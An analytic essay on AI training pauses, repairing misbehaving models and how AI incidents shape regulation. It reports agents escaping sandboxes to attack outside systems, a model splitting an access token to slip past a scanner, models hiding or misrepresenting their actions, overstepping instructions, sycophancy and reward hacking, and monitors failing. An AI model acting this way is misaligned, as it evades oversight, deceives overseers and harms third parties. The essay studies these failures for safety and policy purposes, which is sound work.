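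OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services, and some of the agents escaped and reached the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the search also benefited other companies. OpenAI repaired what the agents had found and resumed training on October 1 with internet access blocked. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a review earlier in the year, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

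Even the length of a pause can be hard to establish. OpenAI says the September pause lasted 11 days, and ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* repeats that figure, but it counts from the incident itself. An Associated Press report carried by KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, dates the decision to halt more widely to September 25, which would make the full pause only six days long. The full pause may have begun earlier, because Kahn quotes an OpenAI safety researcher as saying around that time that use of the most capable models "remains stopped". For the summer pause, the "two weeks" figure is too short, because it covers only one category of training. The largest run and much of the work on Astra stopped for longer. In August, Mia Glaese, who leads safety and alignment at OpenAI, said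 the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model, because of its behavior rather than its abilities. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model more often hid or misrepresented what it had done and used outside tools without asking permission, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further RL training. Customers could still buy the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, judging by OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which compares the new Sol with it and keeps its price. The decision came at an awkward time, just before OpenAI's annual developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a competing model. In mid-November OpenAI released GPT-6.2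 Astra in its place, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

### A promise or a choice

Other people can plan around a pause only if they know that the company will carry it out, and few companies have promised to do so. Stelling and colleagues found "may consider" wording in most frameworks. A company that considers a pause and decides against it has kept its word, so this wording gives outsiders nothing to hold the company to.

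Anthropic weakened its promise in February 2026, when it dropped the rule that missing safeguards would force it to stop. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the condition for pausing will seldom hold, and the new pledge commits Anthropic to very little. Tech Trenches similarly used the phrase "a pledge that never has to be kept" to criticize Anthropic's earlier offer to slow down if every rival did the same.

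Yet nine months after weakening the promise, Anthropic delayed its next model even though no rival did the same. Amodei also says the company would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. A company can therefore behave better than its written policy requires, and a flexible policy that it is honest about may be better than a strict rule it would drop under pressure. But nobody outside Anthropic could have counted on the delay, and nothing would have prevented the company from deciding differently.

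OpenAI's commitments leave it similar discretion. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards when a model becomes Critical, so the company has to pause development only if those safeguards are missing. Forlini, however, describes the framework as committing the company to pause at that level. Company leaders may also reject their advisers' recommendations. In a more recent statement, OpenAI promises to "respond appropriately including by slowing or stopping" when it finds that going ahead would be unacceptably risky, but the company decides both what counts as unacceptable and what response is appropriate.

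The clearest case of a written rule leading to a pause is the August pause on Astra, when OpenAI stopped the jobs that lacked the required safeguards. The rule did not require the pauses after the Hugging Face attack, which involved no model with a Critical rating. In a statement quoted in the discussion thread *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, Altman said that OpenAI believes the whole field will have to agree on safety standards but that it will act alone for now. In 2026 both companies did more than they had promised, which is encouraging about the people in charge that year but is weak evidence of what a company would do if a pause were much more expensive.

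### After an incident or before one

Staff and investors are less likely to object to a pause after an incident, because everyone can see the reason for it. The company also has a specific fault to repair and can say what it must do before starting again. In September, OpenAI named both the gap it had to close and the additional testing it would do.

A drawback of pausing after an incident is that the harm has already happened. Repairs may also focus on the last failure and miss the next one. OpenAI spent much of August strengthening its test environments, restarted its largest run on August 28, and had another escape 23 days later. Kahn takes this as a sign that the August measures were insufficient. They were insufficient to prevent escapes, but detection had improved greatly. In July the agents had been communicating for months without anyone noticing, whereas in September the alarm came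 within minutes and the breach involved a single agent.

Anthropic's delay of pretraining is the main example of a precautionary pause. Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible worry that one had occurred prompted it. The company wanted more time to protect its model weights (the files that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to make its models follow human intentions more reliably. According to Mathur, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

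Acting early is better if the company chooses the right problems, because it can fix them before a more capable model exists to exploit them. But without an incident, the company has no single fault to repair, and it is harder to say when the work is done. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but he has not said which result would satisfy it (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*; WSOC-TV, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

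OpenAI's August pause on Astra avoided most of these problems. OpenAI paused because of tests, without waiting for Astra to attack someone, and each stopped job had to meet stated security requirements before it could restart. OpenAI also moved safety research to the new systems first, so that the work most useful for ending the pause was disrupted least. A company that wanted to pause in advance could copy this by publishing its conditions for restarting when the pause begins. For example, it might require that an outside team try and fail to steal a test copy of the model's weights within a fixed number of weeks.

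### Rivals who keep going

The most common objection to pausing is that competitors will move ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He still wants companies to slow down enough to handle the technology safely.

In a LessWrong comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley put rough numbers on this view. Suppose a company believes the chance of a good outcome is 80% if it moves quickly but only 60% if a rival does. If it stops and a rival takes its place, that chance falls by 20 percentage points, so stopping alone looks like a mistake.

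The same numbers give a different answer for a short delay. Suppose the extra safety work raises the company's own figure from 80% to 82%, and that it would certainly have been first without the delay. If *p* is the chance that the delay lets a rival get there first, the chance of a good outcome becomes

0.82 × (1 − p) + 0.60 × p

This is higher than 80% if *p* is below about 9%. A six-week delay might well meet that condition, but a two-year stop almost certainly would not. The objection is therefore strong against a long pause by one company and much weaker against a short one.

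Those figures also depend on the company's opinion of itself. Every developer may believe it is the careful one, and if they all reason this way, none will slow down, even if all would prefer a slower race. This is why Pachocki told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools for coordinating the pace of development between companies and countries.

Evidence from 2026 on how much a pause sets a developer back is mixed. OpenAI stopped training twice and shelved a flagship model, but by its own figures GPT-6.2 Astra still finished 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on a test of complex professional work. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, though index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Amodei, however, believes that holding back Mythos used up much of Anthropic's lead.

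Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between a ninth and a quarter of such a lead. That is a significant loss, but a lead helps with safety only if the company is willing to give up some of it. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of delay gives up as much progress as 12 weeks would have a year before. A company that expects progress to keep accelerating therefore has a reason to pause early, when each week of delay gives up less progress.

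### The overhang

Another objection is that a pause only stores up progress for later. Chips keep arriving during the pause, and researchers keep finding better training methods. This unused computing power and know-how is called an overhang. When training resumes, the company can use all of it at once, so the next model may be a much larger step than it would have been without the pause. This matters especially for anyone counting on a gradual takeoff, because a larger step makes it less likely that the last model showed milder forms of the next one's problems.

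The size of the step depends on how long the pause lasts and how much it stops. Suppose a company normally brings out a new model every six months, and capability on some measure doubles every four months. Each model is then about 2.8 times as capable as the last. If *I* is the usual interval between models, *P* the length of the pause, and *s* the share of progress that the pause really stops, the next model contains

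I + (1 − s) × P

months of progress. The table gives the result for three pauses, assuming that the company catches up completely with whatever progress continued.

| Pause | Share of progress stopped | Progress in the next model | Step in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6 months | 2.8 times |
| Six weeks | None | 7.5 months | 3.7 times |
| One year | Half | 12 months | 8 times |
| One year | None | 18 months | 23 times |

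Pauses as short as those of 2026 make the next step in capability only slightly larger. A year-long pause could make it much larger, especially if the company stops only the training of large models and continues its research at full speed.

A company can reduce the danger by restarting in stages. In August OpenAI ran smaller training jobs and studied how the models behaved before it restarted its largest run. After a long pause, a company could likewise train models of intermediate size and examine each one, although competitors might gain more ground in the meantime. Moving researchers from capability work to safety work, as Anthropic did, also slows the buildup of know-how.

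The objection applies differently to a hold on release. Training continues, so no computing power goes unused, but people outside the company fall behind. If a model stays private for four months while capability doubles, the public and its lawmakers eventually see a jump twice as large as the company did. They may also miss a decision point unless the company tells them what it has built.

A pause that leaves most work running creates little overhang but also gains little time. A LessWrong user called Archimedes suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would simply use the delay and its computing power for their later training. If so, capability would keep rising through RL, and the delay would mainly give Anthropic time to put security in place before the next base model exists. That is useful, but narrower than the word "pause" implies. A six-week delay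 in one company's training would also do little for a software maintainer who needs six months or a legislature that needs 18 months.

### Pauses that nobody can check

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that its delay took place. Outsiders never saw the original November date, and they will not see pretraining begin. Anthropic set the schedule, announced the change, and will decide when its safety work is good enough to continue. Archimedes asked on similar grounds whether the delay was "safety-washing", a normal gap between training runs presented as caution.

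There is some evidence that Anthropic did change its plans. In its stock market filing of October 26, a month before Amodei's essay, the company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month". Tech Trenches accepts that something probably changed, since a false statement in such a document carries legal risk. Another LessWrong commenter, Jacob Young, expects that an employee would speak out if the delay were a cover for racing ahead. Both arguments make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay. They are weaker evidence that the delay made much difference to the company, because the original date may have been optimistic or the computing power may have been needed elsewhere.

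OpenAI's summer pause raised the same doubts. Some readers took the first announcement to mean that all advanced training had stopped, then noticed that the pause covered only some training and had lasted two weeks. OpenAI did state both limits, but it was the only source for which jobs had stopped.

How easily outsiders can check a pause depends on what the company stops. Anybody can see whether a model is on sale, and customers can test whether it refuses a dangerous request. But the evidence of internal use, RL training and pretraining is mostly in the company's own records. So a company can most easily exaggerate the kinds of pause that are most expensive and do the most to prevent a dangerous model from existing.

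Access for independent evaluators could close part of this gap. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. They could compare the planned schedule with the record of what the computers did. The review of OpenAI by METR and Redwood suggests that access alone may not be enough, since the two groups could find weaknesses but had not yet confirmed the repairs. Evaluators' work would be easier if, before a pause began, companies gave them the date on which training would otherwise have started and the test for resuming it. A company could keep both from its competitors and still let the evaluators report whether it had followed them.

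## Correcting a model after a failure has been seen

Developers usually use much of a pause to try to repair the model. The case for gradual progress depends on these repairs, because seeing a milder form of a dangerous failure in today's model helps only if developers can remove the failure and can tell a real repair from one that makes it harder to see.

### From the first report to a return to use

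A careful repair has eight steps:

1. Limit access to the model, so that it does no more harm while staff study it.
2. Save the model, its settings and the full records of what it did.
3. Reproduce the failure under controlled conditions.
4. Turn the failure into a test for this model and later ones.
5. Look for the cause in training.
6. Choose a remedy: return to an earlier version, retrain, add a safeguard outside the model, or discard it.
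7. Check the result on cases that played no part in the repair.
8. Return the model to use in stages, starting with a few closely watched users.

Anthropic went through most of these steps after Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it.

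How much Anthropic could find out depended on the records it had saved. After searching about 141,000 of them, Anthropic reported three incidents in July 2026. It discovered a fourth, from January, only while collecting records for METR's independent investigation. It then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged but found no other case as serious.

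Anthropic changed its diagnosis of the Mythos 5 incidents after reproducing the failure. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Its researchers then restarted the model from points in the saved record and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards continuing. Correcting the exercise's false statement about internet access would therefore have fixed only part of the problem.

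The researchers also built a simulated version of the exercise to test models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. In every harmful run, the newer models first wrote, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The test therefore can't show how often they would attack a real system, though 30% is too high to dismiss.

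### What speaks for each remedy

Rolling back to an earlier version is the quickest remedy, and the developer already knows how that version behaves. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty model for about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

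OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked good alone but had combined badly. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. No test required for launch measured flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because a small trial group liked it. OpenAI has since promised to add such a test and to let behavior problems block a launch.

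A developer can also roll back part of a training run. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that its Mythos Preview model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company went back to a copy saved before the habit appeared and changed the training tasks so that the model would not learn it again. Anthropic lost only three days of training because staff had noticed the problem early.

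Retraining makes more sense when the fault comes with an ability that the developer wants to keep. OpenAI was in this situation with the long-running research model whose internal use it paused. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 20, 2026) describes what staff had seen. In one task, they told the model to post its results only on Slack, an office chat service, but the public project it was working on asked contributors to submit results to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its closed environment and then submitted its results to GitHub. OpenAI soon withdrew the submission, but other participants had already copied the method, and so had an Anthropic model that another company was testing. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces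 and rejoined them while its program was running.

OpenAI wrote new tests based on these incidents. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them, and the model then followed its instructions for longer. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step in the token case could look harmless on its own. The monitor can stop a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

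To check the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more bad actions than before, and staff rated the missed actions as low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited internal access and several weeks later reported seeing no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. This evidence is encouraging but limited. The replays used settings where the developers already knew what to look for, and OpenAI published no detection rate. One of the missed actions was a command to shut down every program the model had permission to stop on that machine, and the command had no effect only because it timed out. The repair also covered only one model in everyday internal use. OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face on the day it published its account.

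A safeguard outside the model can work before anyone understands the fault. But it doesn't fix the fault, and it may make the same mistakes as the model. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on records of its own incidents, those that could block actions in real time caught the behavior reliably. A monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack because it relied on that reasoning to conclude that the environment was simulated. A developer should therefore have at least one monitor that judges actions without seeing the model's explanation of them.

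### Letting AI search for the repair

Finding a training method that removes a fault takes researchers a lot of time, and AI agents can now do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in small models that anyone can download. The faults included deception, flattery, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

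For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's results and perfect results the method closed on three to five public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark scored zero overall. They disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks.

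For each fault, the model corrected with the leading method also did better than the original on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, the corrected models did better than the original on almost every fault. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

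Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on a method. The researchers covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the average method from six human researchers. The agents' advantage over the best human proposal was only about 20%.

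The humans were also at a disadvantage because they could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favors methods with lucky scores. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. They propose that people choose the tests, agents look for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips, while the human researchers cost $150 an hour, so this division of work could make repairs much cheaper.

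In a further trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full training. Sonnet's best method used only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet was optimizing its score on the same kind of simulated audit that produced these figures, so the small-model experiments, which held out some tests, are better evidence.

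The faults in the study were also unusually easy to work on because public tests for them already existed. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the repairs survive further reinforcement learning, which a model in development would normally undergo. They also expect harder faults to appear only in work that lasts for days. An agent would then need many long runs to test each idea, and repairs might improve more slowly than capabilities do. A developer may soon be able to find a remedy in only days, but the time needed to check it will not fall as quickly.

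A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts for cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. None of these became a reported result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises a less visible problem. Much safety research involves judgments that people find hard to check, so even honest AI agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that nobody notices. Developers would then wrongly believe that the next model was safe. Public benchmarks reduce this risk in Chen's study, but only for faults that somebody already knows how to measure.

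### How a repair can hide a fault

Training changes a model's behavior in the situations that affect its score. If the bad behavior stops in those situations but continues elsewhere, the score looks the same as it would if the behavior had stopped everywhere.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, produced this effect on purpose. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write insecure code without warning the user. Such training can make a model behave badly far outside programming, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. They then tried to repair the models with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Afterwards, GPT-4o gave almost no bad answers to ordinary test questions. When instructed to format its answers like code, it gave bad ones 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often.

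That remainder is small, and the repair had reduced bad answers in both settings. The effect was much larger in models trained on a mix of good and bad examples, which could arise by accident if bad data slips into a large training set. When insecure code made up 20% of the examples, GPT-4o gave bad answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions but 22.3% of the time with the coding format. A developer who tested only with ordinary questions would have passed this model. The experiments were small and used deliberately corrupted models, so the percentages are a poor guide to commercial systems. But the experiments show that a model can do well on standard questions and still have a serious fault.

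The same problem affects inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has used to train its own models. The developer adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior look requested, so that the model does not learn to misbehave when the instruction is absent. Dubiński and colleagues tried this while training GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When they later repeated the instruction, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were bad. The rate fell to 11.6% when the model had written its own training examples.

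A developer can also hide a fault by training on the model's written reasoning. If it penalizes the model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty by cheating without writing the plan down. The developer then loses one of its best ways of noticing the cheating. For this reason Anthropic tries not to train on written reasoning, but in spring 2026 it found that it had done so by accident in a fraction of its training runs. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month, rebuilt the system, and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for various problems, reinstating them only after they were repaired.

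Suppose a company makes 100 separate attempts to repair a model. Twenty remove the fault, 30 only hide it from the company's test, and 50 visibly fail. Fifty models pass the test, but only 20 of them (40%) are fixed. A second, independent check that catches two thirds of the hidden faults would reject 20 of the 50, and 20 of the remaining 30 (67%) would be fixed.

| Stage | Fault removed | Fault hidden | Share of passing models really fixed |
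|---|---|---|---|
| After the company's test | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| After an independent check | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| After retraining the rejected models until they pass the check too | 20 | 30 | 40% |

The last row shows how a company can waste a good check by training the 20 rejected models until they pass it. If this training only teaches them to hide the fault from the second check as well, the company is back at 40% and has no independent check left. It should use the second check to reject models and then try a different kind of repair, without training on the check. Chen and colleagues similarly used the unseen benchmark to choose which method to test further, and judged that method on simulated conversations that had no influence on the choice.

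Passing an independent check is weaker evidence of a real repair when real repairs are rare. If only two attempts in 100 remove the fault and 30 hide it, 12 models pass the same check and only two of them, or 17%, are fixed. The example also assumes that the check catches hidden faults at a steady rate, which could be false if models recognize that they are being tested. A check is more likely to be independent if people who did not make the repair write it, if it uses situations unlike those in the repair, and if some of its evidence comes from ordinary use.

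### Repair without explanation

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against building AI far beyond human ability. Its online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, objects to how companies correct their models. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could identify the probable causes, down to a damaged wire near a leaking pipe, because they understood every part of the spacecraft. AI companies cannot do this because AIs are "grown and not crafted". They retrain a model until the bad behavior remains only in marginal cases, without ever learning what produced it. Flattery was still a problem in August 2025, months after OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update.

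The experiments by Dubiński and colleagues support the first part of this objection, since retraining pushed bad behavior into unusual settings. Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5 supports the second, since it found no single root cause in training for the model's biased reasoning. Leaving a fault in unusual settings may be acceptable if it appears once in a million uses and does little damage, but a fault that could lead to a catastrophe matters even if it is that rare.

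Developers can sometimes trace a fault to a cause in training, even if they cannot explain what happens inside the model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models mentioned goblins and similar creatures increasingly often. Staff noticed that a playful "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. They compared answers from training and found that the reward for this setting favored answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. The habit then spread to answers without the setting. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data.

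Anthropic tested a suspected cause of more dangerous behavior by training a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating or had previously allowed it. In simulations, this model broke out of its closed environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. The experiment comes closer to an accident investigation than the objection suggests, because it shows that a particular flaw in training can produce the failure. It does not show that the flaw caused the real incidents, and Anthropic says that cheating in training was not their only cause.

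Another reply is that a repair can be useful before anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show that they help, even though nobody fully understands how they work. But a model, unlike a drug, may act differently when it is being tested. Tracing a cause also takes time. The goblins first drew attention in November 2025, and by the time OpenAI found the source, GPT-5.5 was already in training. It picked up the same habit, which OpenAI had to suppress with an instruction. If models arrive every few months, a developer may understand one generation's fault only after passing it on to the next.

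Even if the objection is right, repairs may still be useful. But a repair made without knowing the cause of the failure gives little assurance about the next, more capable model, and the argument for gradual progress needs that assurance.

### When to discard the model

Discarding a model costs more than repairing it, but it leaves no hidden part of the fault in use. OpenAI abandoned the model that reached the internet during training in September 2026. It went less far with GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelling the release but keeping the underlying model for further training.

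A rough calculation shows when starting again is worth the delay. Suppose a repaired model has passed the two checks described above, so the chance that it still has the fault is 33%. Suppose also that starting again from a point before the fault appeared would lower this to 5% but take four weeks longer. Starting again then removes 28 percentage points of risk for four weeks of delay, so it is the better choice if a hidden fault would do more damage than about 14 weeks of delay (4 ÷ 0.28). Excessive flattery may well do less damage than that, since users notice it and a company can reverse it in days. A tendency to break into other people's computers would probably do more.

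The case for discarding the model is stronger if the company has already trained it against all its good tests, because the company can no longer tell whether another repair has worked. It is also stronger if nobody knows the cause of the failure, or if the model recognizes tests well enough to hide any remaining fault. The case is weaker if reliable safeguards can contain the fault and only a few trained people use the model. At the end of August, Anthropic's partners still had access to Mythos 5 without its usual protections against hacking, and the company was writing safety practices for them. This arrangement depended heavily on the partners' own precautions.

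A company that saves copies of a model often during training loses less work if it has to discard a faulty version. Anthropic lost three days of work on Mythos Preview, but a company that discovers a fault after months of training, with no clean copy, may have to start again. It will then be under much more pressure to accept a doubtful repair. It is therefore worth saving copies often, and testing each one, before anything has gone wrong.

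Starting again with a new model also fails if that model learns from the same flawed tasks or from the old model's answers. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5, which it attributes to developers reusing models' answers as training material. A company that discards a model for a serious fault also has to find and remove that model's answers from its training data.

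## Passing rules after visible harm

A company can retrain or discard its own model, but it takes a body such as a legislature to make its rivals do the same. People who expect a gradual takeoff often count on warning shots, meaning alarming events short of catastrophe, to prompt legislatures to act. In other fields, some accidents have led to strict laws within months, while others have led to very little legal change.

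### How an accident turns into a law

The political scientist John Kingdon explained part of the difference in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on years of interviews about US health and transport policy. He found three largely separate activities. Officials notice problems. Specialists write and revise proposals, often for years without a crisis. Politicians respond to elections, lobbying and the public mood. A law becomes possible when somebody joins a recognized problem to a workable proposal at a favorable political moment. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. Windows are usually short, because attention moves on or officials feel they have dealt with the problem.

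An accident can expose a problem and, if it is bad enough, create the political will to act, but someone still has to write the law. Deciding which companies it covers, what they must do, who checks, and what happens if they refuse can take longer than public alarm lasts. Legislators in a hurry therefore tend to pass whatever already exists in draft, even if it was written for a different problem.

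Congress tightened drug rules after thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957 and that many women took for morning sickness. The company withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961, after doctors had linked it to severe limb defects in newborns. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. It never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the American manufacturer for better safety data, but the manufacturer had given samples to more than a thousand doctors. The Washington Post told Kelsey's story on July 15, 1962, and President Kennedy signed new drug amendments 87 days later, on October 10.

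Congress could move so fast because Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959 and already had a bill, though it was struggling. One of its main aims was to lower drug prices. Congress dropped most of the price measures, kept a requirement that manufacturers prove a drug works, and required the FDA to approve each new drug before sale. Previously, a drug could go on the market if the FDA didn't object in time. The older law had been enough for Kelsey to keep thalidomide out, so the disaster's best-known legal result, proof of effectiveness, had little to do with the harm thalidomide caused.

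COVID-19 was a far larger disaster but led to much less preparation for the next one. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on March 11, 2020, and estimates that about 15 million more people than usual died in 2020 and 2021. In September 2021 the White House proposed a preparedness program costing about $65 billion, but Congress never funded it on that scale. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, and they left the rules on sharing samples of dangerous microbes to a later annex.

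In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares add the example of gain-of-function research, some of which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. They take no position on whether a laboratory leak caused the pandemic, but they argue that the possibility alone should have been enough for governments to ban the riskiest experiments, which only a small number of researchers conduct. Yet in August 2025 the work was continuing largely without restriction around the world, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that political quarrels have made a ban harder to pass than before.

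Governments responded to the pandemic, and companies developed vaccines in under a year. It was harder to win support for preparing for the next one. Preparation costs money every year without a visible benefit, there was no single industry to regulate, and people still disagreed about the cause. For the drug amendments, the cause was known, there was one industry to regulate, and an agency and a bill already existed.

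### What a warning shot needs

Eight conditions determine whether the regulatory response to an AI accident is likely to resemble the response to thalidomide or to COVID-19. The table applies them to the security breaches of 2026.

| Condition | What it means | The breaches of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Such an event can plausibly happen | Met: it happened at several companies |
| Timely | It comes early enough for a response to help | Probably met: developers could still stop the models |
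| Visceral | People feel it and do not just read about it | Weak |
| Sudden | The harm arrives within a short time | Partly met: the attacks were quick, but news of them came out over months |
| Unexpected | It changes the minds of people who had not foreseen it | Partly met: safety researchers had, most voters probably had not |
| Attributed to AI | People accept that AI was a cause | Met |
| Backlash | It creates hostility to further AI development | Met, but mixed with anger about other things |
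| Response ready | Somebody has a workable policy to hand | Partly met: several drafts existed, with large gaps |

The best-known breach was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems during hacking exercises. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) names Meta as a third company whose models had got past its safeguards. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had probed US government sites. The year's incidents also included the breach of a portal for Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people.

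The cause was unusually clear in the company cases. OpenAI and Anthropic had records of what their agents did and published accounts of it, so nobody could plausibly blame human hackers. Other AI disasters would be much harder to trace. Scientists still can't agree on where COVID-19 came from, and it would be even harder to show that someone had designed a virus with a chatbot's help. After a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, it was unclear from early accounts whether AI had played any part.

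Most people, however, had no reason to notice the breaches in their own lives. By contrast, when criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the company shut down its pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States, and drivers queued for gasoline. The attackers never touched the pipeline's controls. The 2015 hack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours was more technically impressive but drew much less attention abroad. Of the AI incidents, the Medicare breach was the most likely to worry people personally, since tens of millions of Americans depend on the program, but someone can break into a portal without patients noticing.

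Voters were unhappy about AI by November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. On the same day, voters passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centers. The poll is a poor measure of alarm about runaway agents, because someone worried about electricity bills would have given the same answer. Banning a local data center also doesn't change how a company tests its models. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes a proposal from researchers who fear that anger at AI will lead to badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on data centers.

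Alarm can also increase demand for AI. If models can break into networks, the obvious defense is a better model that finds the vulnerabilities first. Amodei writes that well-built AI is likely to be among the best tools against careless or malicious AI, and he may be right. But a legislator who draws only this lesson from a breach will fund cyber defense without regulating AI developers.

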